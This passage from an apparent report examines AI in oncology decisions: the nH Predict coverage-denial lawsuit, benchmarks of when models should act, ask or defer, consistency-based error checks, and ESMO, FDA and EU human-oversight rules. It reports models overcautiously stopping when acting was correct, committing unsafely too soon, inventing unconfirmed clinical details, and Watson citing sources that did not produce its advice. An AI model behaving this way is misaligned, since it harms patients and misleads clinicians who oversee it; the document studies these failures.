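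The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises the main allegation, which is that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to deny care that the patients' plans covered. The families also allege that the program overrode doctors' decisions. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* adds that STAT reported on internal documents in which managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the program projected.

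UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for Optum, the part of the company that developed the tool, told Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*) that nH Predict only helps staff tell families and care providers what care a patient may need. The spokesperson said that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, and that the lawsuit "has no merit".

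How far employees could depart from the projections depends on how the 1% goal was applied. If it applied to every patient, they could depart from a projected 20-day stay by only about five hours, and calling the program a guide would make little practical difference. If it applied to an average over many patients, they would have had much more freedom in each case.

No court had settled that question by August 2026. A judge let some of the claims proceed in February 2025, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over many internal documents, granting six of the families' seven requests at least in part, as Becker's reported. The District Court later gave the families until 14 September to submit expert evidence for a class action on behalf of other members. In August, the two sides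 were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence to the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to the families' *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

### Should software apply an agreed rule?

The families in Minnesota needed a court order to learn more about how UnitedHealth used its program, but anyone can read the Korean insurer's conditions or NICE's threshold. A health system that has debated and published such a rule could let software apply it to individual patients.

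The best argument for letting software ration treatment is fairness. Two patients with the same facts would get the same answer, whichever hospital they attended and however well they argued. Justice is one of the four principles of medical ethics, and inconsistent rationing violates it even when each doctor means well. Doctors could also concentrate on the patient in front of them and leave the budget to others. Anyone could test the software in advance on invented patients who differ only in race or income. Such tests matter because models may be biased when they aren't given rules to follow. *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction* cites a study in which patients' race, gender and sexual orientation influenced how a model allocated scarce life-saving care.

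One objection is that a rule can be public and consistent but still unfair. Under a rule based on quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), for example, an extra year of life might count as 0.8 QALYs for someone who is otherwise fairly healthy, but as 0.5 for someone with a serious permanent disability. A drug that gives both of them that year therefore looks less worthwhile for the disabled patient, and software would apply the same bias in every case. Public debate may correct such a rule, but the people the rule disadvantages are often a minority.

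Written rules are also incomplete. NICE's committees can use their judgement within the threshold range, and sometimes beyond it. Specialists who reviewed Seo and colleagues' Korean cases pointed out that the insurer pays for some regimens even when patients do not strictly meet the conditions. Software that followed the text exactly would end this leniency. Some of it may be favouritism, but some probably corrects for outdated conditions.

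Defenders of software can reply that the health system should write justified exceptions into the rule, where everyone can see them. This reply is good for exceptions that come up often, but weaker for the many cancer patients whose situations nobody foresaw.

A language model is poorly suited to applying a fixed rule because it may guess at missing facts. An ordinary program can apply the Korean conditions without guessing. If the patient fails any condition, she is not eligible. If she fails none but a fact is missing, the program prompts the user for it. Otherwise she is eligible. A language model could still help by finding the facts in her records and quoting the passages they came from.

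Someone would still have to code the rules correctly. A nurse who reviews insurance claims initially disagreed with the specialists on 11 of the 222 Korean cases, because the invented patients did not reflect every condition in the guideline. Experts can make such mistakes even with the guideline in front of them, and a program would repeat each mistake for every patient it affected.

A wrong refusal can also do more harm than a wrong approval, because the health system may be able to recover the money it spent, but a patient may not live long enough to wait months for treatment. A cautious health system could therefore let the program approve patients who clearly meet every condition and send all the others to a person who can ask for missing facts or make an exception.

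## Whether models know when to stop

An insurer's program can pass a claim to a person whenever the record fails a written condition, but no list of such conditions exists for treatment advice. If doctors are to review only the hard cases, the model, or some check on it, has to identify them.

### The Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested this with 2,005 questions called the Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark. They built 1,586 of the questions from 69 NCCN guidelines and 419 from published case reports of advanced colorectal cancer. In May 2026 they gave the questions to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude scored highest on the guideline questions, at 37.2%. On 845 questions (42.1%), no model gave a correct answer.

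| What the model has to do | Questions | No model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Deal with several permitted treatments | 920 | 21.7% |
| Ask for a missing fact | 348 | 47.4% |
| Move to another section of the same guideline | 136 | 77.2% |
| Find the right pathway before starting on it | 110 | 64.5% |
| Name the evidence that would settle the choice | 69 | 34.8% |
| Name the treatment in a colorectal case report | 419 | 66.3% |

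Three other questions have only one permitted path. For example, a patient has metastatic colorectal cancer, but the record lacks the result of a gene test that determines whether certain drugs can work. The model should ask for the result before recommending one of those drugs. If a woman with breast cancer develops brain metastases, the model should move from the section on drug treatment to the one on the brain.

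A program compares each answer with the key and marks it correct, partial or incorrect. It also labels the type of failure. "Unsafe overreach" means acting when the key's answer is to stop, "premature commitment" means choosing a treatment before confirming that the patient is eligible, and "false stop" means stopping when there was enough information to proceed.

The paper is inconsistent about its largest group of questions. It describes them as choices between permitted treatments, but it also counts all 920 among the 1,337 guideline questions (84%) on which a model should ask for more information before acting. It may therefore have labelled a model's behaviour unsafe when the model picked one of two permitted drug combinations without asking first.

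### How firm is the 42%?

The answer key for a question based on a case report is the treatment one team of doctors gave. Since published cases are often unusual, a model can fail these questions by recommending standard treatment. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and report results for case-report and guideline questions separately; 35.7% of the guideline questions went unsolved.

A program scores each response by matching its words against an answer key. When the key calls for action, the program compares the model's next step with the key's wording and requires an overlap of 0.35. When the key calls for more information, it matches the facts requested, using a list of synonyms. Two oncologists reviewed a sample of the program's verdicts and agreed with 93.1% of them.

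That is good agreement for a single verdict, but a question is truly unsolved only if the program was right to reject all nine answers. On 481 of the 845 unsolved questions, every model received "partial". One of the oncologists disagreed with 9% of the partial verdicts they reviewed. If the answers in dispute were all correct, and the program's mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one correct answer among nine partial ones would be 1 − 0.91⁹, or 57%. With the other oncologist's rate of 2.7%, it would be 22%.

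The real effect is probably smaller, because an oddly worded key would hurt all nine models' scores at once. The oncologists also thought some of the "correct" verdicts were too generous, which would shift the total the other way. Still, a small error rate in the scoring could change the headline figure a lot. Zhang and colleagues note that the oncologists endorsed every "incorrect" verdict in their sample, but those 481 questions have no incorrect verdicts. They also report that the partial answers on unsolved questions averaged only 0.09 out of 1 for content, though that score comes from the same word matching.

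Two other oncologists checked the answer key for 80 of the unsolved questions, without seeing any model's answer. Both could trace 76 of the 80 answers to the guideline, and both judged only 2 to be wrong. Errors in the answer key therefore explain little of the failure on guideline questions. But only 3 of the 80 questions came from case reports, which make up a third of the unsolved questions. The reviewers could also call an answer "arguable", which did not count as wrong.

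The models failed many questions that have good answers, but 42.1% probably overestimates the share they were unable to answer. Stronger models have come out since, including the versions of GPT-6 and Claude Fable that BEACON is testing, but such work may still be difficult for newer models. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (de Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) used a different scoring method on 72 real patients, and its best system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.594 out of 1.

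### Acting too soon and stopping too often

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made unsafe commitments at rates of 20.6% and 20.9% on the guideline questions, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the other seven models. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning for decisiveness, though they could observe only the models' behavior, not their training.

The two models also chose to proceed more often, on 27% and 33% of questions, compared with 5.2% to 9.0% for the others. They proceeded three to six times as often and made three to five times as many unsafe commitments, so each decision to proceed may have been no more likely to be unsafe than the other models' decisions.

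According to the paper's answer key, acting is correct on about 16% of the guideline questions. The two decisive models acted about twice that often, and the seven cautious models at most about half that often. A cautious model looks safe on this benchmark partly because stopping is usually the right answer. The proportion of cases where acting is correct may be very different in a clinic, where many patients have already had their tests.

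Excess caution may also explain some of the failures that Zhang and colleagues interpret as poor judgement about which pathway applies. Six of the seven cautious models correctly answered fewer than 3% of the questions about moving to another section. A model that nearly always requests more information will fail these questions even if it could identify the right pathway. Caution can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.5 wasn't overly cautious and still got 86% of them wrong.

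A model update can shift this balance. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped to ask for evidence 155 times and received 104 labels for acting too soon. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stopped to ask for evidence 4 times and received 331 such labels.

### Pooling the models

If one model misses a question, another may get it right. Counting a question as solved when any of the nine models answered it correctly raised the share of solved questions to 57.9%. But a doctor with nine different recommendations would still have to know which to follow. For 235 of the 1,160 solved questions, only one model was right, and a majority vote would usually have discarded its answer.

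*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how large this gap can be in another field. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, below the best single model (90.5%). The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so voting often reinforced the mistake. The 57.9% is an upper limit on what choosing among the nine models' answers could have achieved, and a realistic method would probably have scored well below it.

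### Looking for missing information

The benchmark tests one decision at a time. In practice, a doctor orders a test, reads the result and then decides what else to find out. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) imitated this process with 20 invented, deliberately difficult blood cancer cases. Each of 32 models was given only the start of a case and could request one piece of information at a time before giving a diagnosis and treatment plan. The case then moved from the first clinic visit to the hospital ward and later to long-term planning, and more tests became available.

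Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 68.1%. On average, the models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, where the genetic results that guide treatment first appeared. The average number of requests fell from 7.5 in the first round to 1.8 in the last. In one case, the patient's bone marrow disorder had turned into acute leukaemia. Twenty-six of the 29 models that began with the right diagnosis did not give a fully correct final diagnosis, mostly because they named the leukaemia without its exact subtype and risk group.

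Models that obtained more of the information scored higher overall (correlation 0.69). Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models' main problem is failing to seek information, not lacking medical knowledge. The correlation only weakly supports this, because a stronger model may both know more and ask better questions. Running the same cases with all the results supplied at the start would help separate the effects of knowledge and information-seeking. No doctors took the test, so it is unclear how much of the available information a specialist would have requested. GPT-5 Mini, one of the 32 models, graded all the answers, although its grades agreed well with a haematologist's.

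How the doctor phrases the question also matters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, a study from October, tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose. The newest models included GPT-5.6 Luna. Specialists designed checklists for each patient at up to six stages of care, with 17,688 criteria in all, and a language model marked the answers. The marks distinguish a decision that the model left out from one that it got wrong:

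| Stage of care | Decisions left out | Decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First tests | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Side effects | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | 30.4% | 1.0% |

During the first tests, models often suggested a biopsy and scans but did not suggest screening for hepatitis B or checking the patient's hearing and teeth before radiotherapy. A longer prompt might prevent such omissions, but it would help less with staging, where the models nearly always gave an answer and were often wrong. Even GPT-5.1, which made the best decisions overall, got 29.4% of staging decisions wrong.

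The researchers then varied the question while keeping the records and checklists the same. When they asked only for the patient's current status and the next step, decision quality fell for all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points out of 100 compared with a question that named the task. Part of that drop was unavoidable because the checklist included items that nobody had asked for, but busy doctors do ask short questions.

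A detailed prompt that listed what to cover raised the quality of decisions by a median of 2.2 points, but it also made the answers of 28 models less faithful to the records. In one case, a model stated that a patient had inflammation of the oesophagus, which nobody had confirmed, and recommended interrupting radiotherapy without checking whether the patient was still receiving it. Requiring an entry under every heading may lead a model to fill some of them with guesses when it should stop.

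There is no firm standard for when a model should stop. One group of criteria covered whether a model had judged the patient's current state correctly and whether there was enough evidence for a decision. Three clinicians marked a sample of answers and agreed on only 69% of these criteria, less than for any other group of criteria.

### Deciding, asking or deferring

Sometimes the missing fact does not exist, or specialists disagree. A system then needs to defer, which means handing a person the case because the system should not decide it. Asking for more information and deferring are different actions, but many tests combine them into a single option to abstain.

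In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 choose between giving a diagnosis, asking for one more fact and deferring to a clinician. They revealed a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the information about each of 50 invented patients from across medicine, which made 200 situations. In 137 of them, at least two of the models chose different actions. With all the information revealed, Qwen still asked for another fact half of the time, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT, though the prompt did not tell the models that nothing was left. Yang and Wu ran GPT with its reasoning switched off, so its usual behaviour may differ.

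In another test, Qwen could only decide or abstain. It made 32 wrong diagnoses, 14 of which it no longer made when it could also ask or defer. The published totals imply that only one of the 14 became a correct diagnosis and that Qwen passed the other 13 to a clinician. With the extra options, Qwen also lost 43 of its 105 correct diagnoses, and its overall rate of wrong diagnoses hardly changed. The extra options therefore made Qwen less useful without making it clearly safer.

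Other tests suggest that models abstain too seldom. *CLEAR* (2026) gave models a choice between one wrong answer and a request for help, and on average they asked for help only 36% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. How often a model abstains can depend as much on the prompt as on the case. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), the small model Qwen3-14B abstained on 22% of questions when asked directly, but on only 1% when the prompt included worked examples, even though its accuracy with those examples was 62%.

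### Disagreement as a warning sign

A hospital can run the same case through a model several times and treat inconsistent answers as a warning, rather than rely on the model to decide when to stop. *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 121 patients with non-small cell lung cancer. Thirteen oncologists traced each patient's path through the NCCN guideline, taking an average of 46.5 minutes per case. The researchers then ran the models ten times on each case. The best models, GPT-5 and o3, reached the same treatment as the oncologists for only 36.4% of patients.

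A simple statistical model then used how often the runs agreed to estimate whether each recommendation was right. The researchers measured how well this worked by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

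Suppose a model is run ten times for each of seven patients. It gives the right treatment for three patients, with 10, 9 and 6 runs in agreement, and the wrong treatment for the other four, with 10, 7, 4 and 3 runs in agreement. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 12 pairs. The right answer has more agreement in 8 pairs and ties in one, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 8.5 / 12, or 0.71.

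The check in CancerGUIDE averaged 0.804, but that version also used agreement between different models. A model's agreement with itself was a weaker guide, and for DeepSeek-R1 a check without the other models reached only 0.582. Llama 3.3 also inflated the average. The check scored 0.981 for that model, whose errors were easy to predict because it was right for just 11% of patients. A simple average of the other models' scores would be about 0.78. CancerGUIDE tested the check on 30% of the patients, or about 36 people, so all these figures are imprecise.

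The oncologists' paths are also an imperfect reference. When two oncologists traced the same 11 cases, they reached the same treatment in 7.

The value to patients of an AUROC of 0.8 depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a hospital sets a threshold that lets through 55% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, roughly what a check with that AUROC could achieve. If the model is right for 36 of 100 patients, about 20 right and 10 wrong recommendations get through, so a third of the accepted advice is wrong. If it is right for 80 of 100, 44 right and 3 wrong ones get through, and the wrong share falls to about 6%. Doctors would then have to review the other 53 patients, 36 of whom had received good advice.

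Some of the inconsistency is harmless, as when a model alternates between chemotherapy and surveillance for a patient whose guideline permits either. Deferring such cases to a clinician is still sensible, but checking for inconsistency would miss many other decisions that depend on values, because models tend to repeat one answer even on dilemmas that divide physicians.

### Confident mistakes

In the example with seven patients, all ten runs produced the same wrong answer in one case, so no threshold on agreement can catch it without also rejecting every right answer. Repeating a question shows how much a model's answers vary, but not whether the association behind them is true. A model that learned from its training text to recommend sacituzumab govitecan for bladder cancer could recommend it in all ten runs, because each run draws on the same outdated knowledge.

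Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well such checks detect self-consistent errors. They asked small open-weight models general knowledge questions. When a model's first answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more and classed the error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the first. A standard check based on variation between answers separated right answers from inconsistent errors well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, roughly what guessing would achieve. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

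A second model may help catch self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made one, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the Colombian result, in which models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The 87% covers only models that had already failed a question with a short list of options, while the 9.6% also reflects the questions that Llama got right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer, so the best available pair of models may be worse at catching each other's mistakes than two weaker ones from different companies.

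Shared mistakes need a check that does not depend on what any model has learned. A program can reject advice that cites a replaced edition of a guideline, or defer any patient whose stage or test results are missing. Doctors can also review a random sample of the answers on which every run agreed. If 5 out of 100 were wrong, the hospital could estimate that about 5% of such answers are mistaken, which it could not learn from counting disagreements.

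Deferring a case helps only if the person who receives it decides well. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than they did without a model.

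## What human review is required and whether it works

ESMO's guidance for oncologists, US law and EU law all rely on clinicians to check the software's advice. But in experiments where software gave doctors wrong advice, many accepted it.

### The ESMO guidance

In October 2025 ESMO published its first guidance on language models, known as ELCAP, in *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (Wong, Verlingue and colleagues, 2025). Between November 2024 and February 2025, a panel of 20 experts in fields such as oncology, biostatistics and ethics reviewed the literature and then used the Delphi method, in which experts rate draft statements separately, see each other's ratings, and rate the statements again. The panel agreed on 23 statements, according to NCT Dresden's *Safe use of large language models in oncology* (2025). ELCAP is therefore expert opinion informed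 by studies, much like many of the treatment guidelines that the software draws on.

The panel sorted language models by who uses them:

| Type of use | Examples | What ELCAP asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By patients | Chatbots for education or symptoms | Supervision by the care team, and a clear route to a person when something is wrong |
| 2. By clinicians | Treatment advice, documentation, translation | Formal validation, stated limitations, and a human who is accountable for each clinical decision |
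| 3. In the background of hospital records | Data extraction, summaries, matching patients to trials | Testing before use, continuous monitoring, and new validation when the data sources change |

Clinicians have responsibilities under each type. Miriam Koopman, an ELCAP author, said in ESMO Daily Reporter's *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology* that clinicians should help patients use chatbots responsibly and know which background systems their hospital runs. She also warned that gaps in a record can lead a model to invent clinical details.

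The types can interact. Suppose a background program summarises a patient's file and leaves out her heart disease, and a second program then recommends a drug that is dangerous for the heart. A doctor who checks the recommendation against the summary will find nothing wrong.

ELCAP covers only software that assists a clinician, and its panel deferred guidance on agents that act without a prompt. Making doctors accountable for mistakes doesn't help them notice those mistakes.

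### American law

Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision support has been exempt from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the exemption. It is not binding, but it shows which products the agency intends to pursue. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), exempt software must meet four conditions:

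1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests.
2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a guideline or a published study.
3. It supports the judgement of health professionals without replacing it. Software that advises patients does not qualify.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

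The first condition matters for advice about mutations. Software that lists the matching lung cancer drugs can be exempt if a doctor types in the result of an authorised EGFR test. Software that reads the variant file from a DNA sequencer is a device, even if it recommends the same drug.

The FDA relaxed the third condition in January 2026. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, exempt software previously had to offer a list of treatments. The agency now tolerates a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. A program that recommended only chemotherapy to a patient when the guideline also allows surveillance would apparently still not be exempt.

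The fourth condition calls for human review. The guidance gives the example of software that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by the outcomes in a database of clinical studies. To be exempt, the software should provide the full study reports, summarise how strong each study is, identify the studies that best match the patient, and explain how it ranked the drugs. A similar program for depression fails the condition because it neither provides the full reports nor identifies the best-matching studies. Watson for Oncology would have had trouble meeting the condition because its ranking method was confidential.

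Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth condition, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. In the 2022 version, urgency counted against software under the third condition, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Covington adds that the FDA has not addressed tools that rely on emerging evidence or proprietary algorithms. The FDA's position on software that advises on rare cancers is therefore unclear, because emerging evidence may be the only evidence available.

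The condition has two weaknesses. First, it requires only that the software make review possible, so a product can qualify even if no doctor reads the studies. Second, the sources a language model displays may not be what produced its answer. Watson, for example, attached articles to recommendations that came from its trainers in New York.

The rules may change again. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess them before and after they go on sale. One idea is to require some of these devices to demonstrate competence in their intended clinical tasks, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026).

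### European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

Most cancer decision support that counts as a medical device will fall under this duty. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that a device is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it usually does for such software. Manufacturers' associations had asked for the requirements to apply only through device law, but lawmakers refused.

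However, the duty does not apply to these products yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law the Council of the EU approved in June 2026, postponed it by a year, to 2 August 2028. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments were in force by 29 July.

The requirements could also shrink before they apply. The European Commission may now limit them where device law already contains equivalent ones, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would leave the AI Act only a small role for medical devices. Until one of these changes happens, manufacturers have to prepare for both the AI Act and device law.

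Legal scholars doubt that awareness is enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on AI providers and doesn't properly address how the design of the software and the setting in which people use it contribute to the bias. A company that warns doctors about over-reliance still can't give them more than six minutes per patient. Awareness is also hard to enforce, because an inspector can't easily establish whether a doctor was aware of the bias at a particular time.

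### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Several experiments, two of them involving cancer, have measured how often clinicians accept wrong advice. They tested diagnosis, and doctors may behave differently when they choose a treatment.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign 40 mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggestion supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 wrong.

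| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, given that 70% of the suggestions were right. Inexperienced radiologists did worse than someone who accepted every suggestion, and the most experienced did barely better. Wrong suggestions were much more common than they would be in a good product, and choosing between neighbouring categories can be a matter of opinion. Even so, experience clearly did not protect the readers, since even the best group misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

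Explanations might help doctors notice bad advice, which is the premise of the FDA's fourth condition. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this outside oncology in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed invented patients who had acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with a good model and fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased one. When the biased model displayed an explanation, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and this smaller fall could be due to chance.

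Those explanations were images that highlighted parts of a chest X-ray. A dated guideline passage is much easier to check, so the FDA's approach may work better for treatment advice than this result suggests, but only if the doctor can compare the passage with something else.

Training is the other remedy. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. One group received ChatGPT's advice on six general medical cases, and the other received the same advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. The study had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have reduced the effect of the errors, but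 it did not prevent it, which is a problem for a law that relies on awareness.

Automation bias was less common in a study of 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked them to estimate first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate at a rate of 7%, but the advice improved their performance overall. Answering alone first may have made them harder to sway, though the studies' tasks differ too much to be sure. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

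The evidence from tumour boards is more favourable. ESMO's *Artificial intelligence can assist multidisciplinary tumour boards make faster and data-informed decisions* reports two studies in which professionals with AI support made fewer errors and agreed more often. Fewer errors would be a benefit if the people counting them did not know which decisions had involved AI. Higher agreement is weaker evidence, because doctors would also agree more if they all accepted the same wrong suggestion.

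### When a reviewer adds little

Some people argue that review by a tired or less expert doctor adds little. Their case becomes clearer with some arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of the software's recommendations that are right, *k* the share of right recommendations that the reviewer keeps, and *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects. Then

share right after review = a × k + (1 − a) × c

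Human review raises accuracy only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. At the rates in the mammography study, the inexperienced radiologists would improve only on software that is right less than 49% of the time, and the most experienced only on software that is right less than 72% of the time. As software gets better, fewer reviewers can raise its average accuracy. Reviewers may also trust it more and correct fewer of its mistakes.

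The argument works only if all errors are equally harmful, and they aren't. Suppose software gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right, 90 are wrong but not dangerous, and 10 are dangerous. A reviewer corrects 8 of the dangerous ones and 12 of the other wrong ones, but also replaces 40 good treatments with slightly worse ones. Accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, but the number of dangerous recommendations falls from 10 to 2. Most patients would want that reviewer. Even a junior doctor could have stopped Watson's advice for the man with severe bleeding.

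A doctor with less expertise may also know things that are missing from the file given to the software. The file may omit other illnesses, as most of the case summaries in the study by Krollmann and colleagues did. A family doctor who knows that the patient can't climb a flight of stairs can correct a model's advice despite knowing far less about oncology. The argument is strongest when the reviewer has the same file as the software, less expertise and little time, which probably describes much routine sign-off.

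Reviewers' skills may also decline. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The study was not randomised, so another change at the same time may explain the drop. Johnetta Blakely, an oncologist in Tennessee, raised the same worry about treatment decisions at a 2026 conference, comparing doctors who rely on AI to her children, who can't find their way without GPS.

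One expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says too many people regard human oversight as a panacea. A hospital can test whether its own oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can show that a doctor signed every recommendation, but not whether the signature made a difference. To find that out, the hospital could run a small experiment in which it gives its doctors 40 old cases, 10 of them with deliberately wrong advice, and counts how many wrong recommendations they accept and how many right ones they reject. Those counts give *c* and *k* for the hospital's own staff.

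### One patient, four kinds of review

A single sign-off can't cover every kind of problem, as a hypothetical case shows. A 71-year-old man has bladder cancer that has spread and has grown despite platinum chemotherapy and immunotherapy. His pathology report describes a rare sarcomatoid tumour, whose cells have come to resemble those of a sarcoma. The hospital's software recommends sacituzumab govitecan and cites the 2024 European guideline.

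The first check is whether the cited source has a newer edition. A pharmacist who looks for one will find that the advice has been removed, and why. Opening only the cited edition would not show this. The check takes a few minutes and no special knowledge of bladder cancer, and it works because the right answer is written down and dated. The FDA's guidance helps by suggesting that software identify the date or version of the guidelines it uses.

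If the current guideline has no recommendation for a patient's type of tumour, a source check will find nothing, and a second general oncologist would be guessing too. The patient's doctor should send the case to a specialist centre, where pathologists can confirm the diagnosis and some of the oncologists may have treated similar patients. The centre's plan is still one opinion, and others might differ, as they did in the sarcoma ring trial, so the referring doctor should ask which other options the centre considered and why it rejected them.

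The centre replies that an older chemotherapy drug and care aimed only at comfort would both be reasonable. The choice depends on how the man wants to spend the coming months, so more expertise won't settle it. He needs a doctor to explain what each option is likely to involve and ask what matters to him. It is better to have this conversation before anyone shows him the software's recommendation, which he might otherwise mistake for the medical answer. The man can also check whether the record describes his wishes correctly.

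Finally, the centre mentions a newer drug that might help but that the health service does not fund for his cancer. His doctor should not overrule that decision in the clinic, because patients with persuasive doctors would then get more than others. The funding rule needs a separate review by a body that publishes its reasons, answers to the public and hears appeals. The doctor should check that the software applied the rule to the right facts, tell the man that the drug exists, and apply for an exception if there are grounds for one.

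The order of these reviews matters because, if the conversation had come first, the man might have spent it considering a drug that the guideline had already dropped. If the doctor had asked only a colleague in the same clinic to countersign the plan, the colleague could have missed all four problems.

### The cost in time

Thorough review takes longer than most clinics can spare. In CancerGUIDE, tracing a patient through the guideline took an average of 46.5 minutes. At that rate, a doctor would need 15.5 hours a week to review 20 patients. If the software is meant to save time, checking everything from the beginning defeats that purpose.

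Lighter checks also take a lot of time in total. *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence, whose search tool answers doctors' medical questions, told the conference it handles about 2 million queries a day. Doctors would need 100,000 hours a day to spend three minutes on the sources behind each answer, so they probably spend less. The company has added a letter grade for the quality of the studies behind an answer, partly in response to concerns about over-reliance. The grade saves time, but it can't reveal that the tool retrieved the wrong studies. The company describes this as the tool's main type of failure, and it happens when a doctor frames the question poorly.

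Blakely uses the tool in a rural area, where she now sees cancers she once rarely treated. Doctors like her probably gain the most from such advice, but they are less able to judge it than specialists in those cancers. She compares the tool's answers with her colleagues' advice, which is a sensible check because her colleagues are less likely to make the same mistakes as the software.

Hospitals can save time by fitting the type of review to the type of problem. A program can compare the dates of cited guidelines for every patient at almost no cost. Specialist centres need to see only the few patients whose cases no guideline covers, but someone has to identify those patients, and models often fail to defer to a clinician when they should. The conversation about values can't be shortened much, but AI might free up some of the time it takes. Blakely used to take her charts home every day,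 and now that software drafts her notes, she does so about once a quarter.

### Liability

Who is liable for a mistake affects how carefully everyone checks. Blakely told the conference that if her name is on an order, she should be responsible for it, and that she would never let an AI agent place orders for her. She thought it was unclear whether the software's makers would share the liability.

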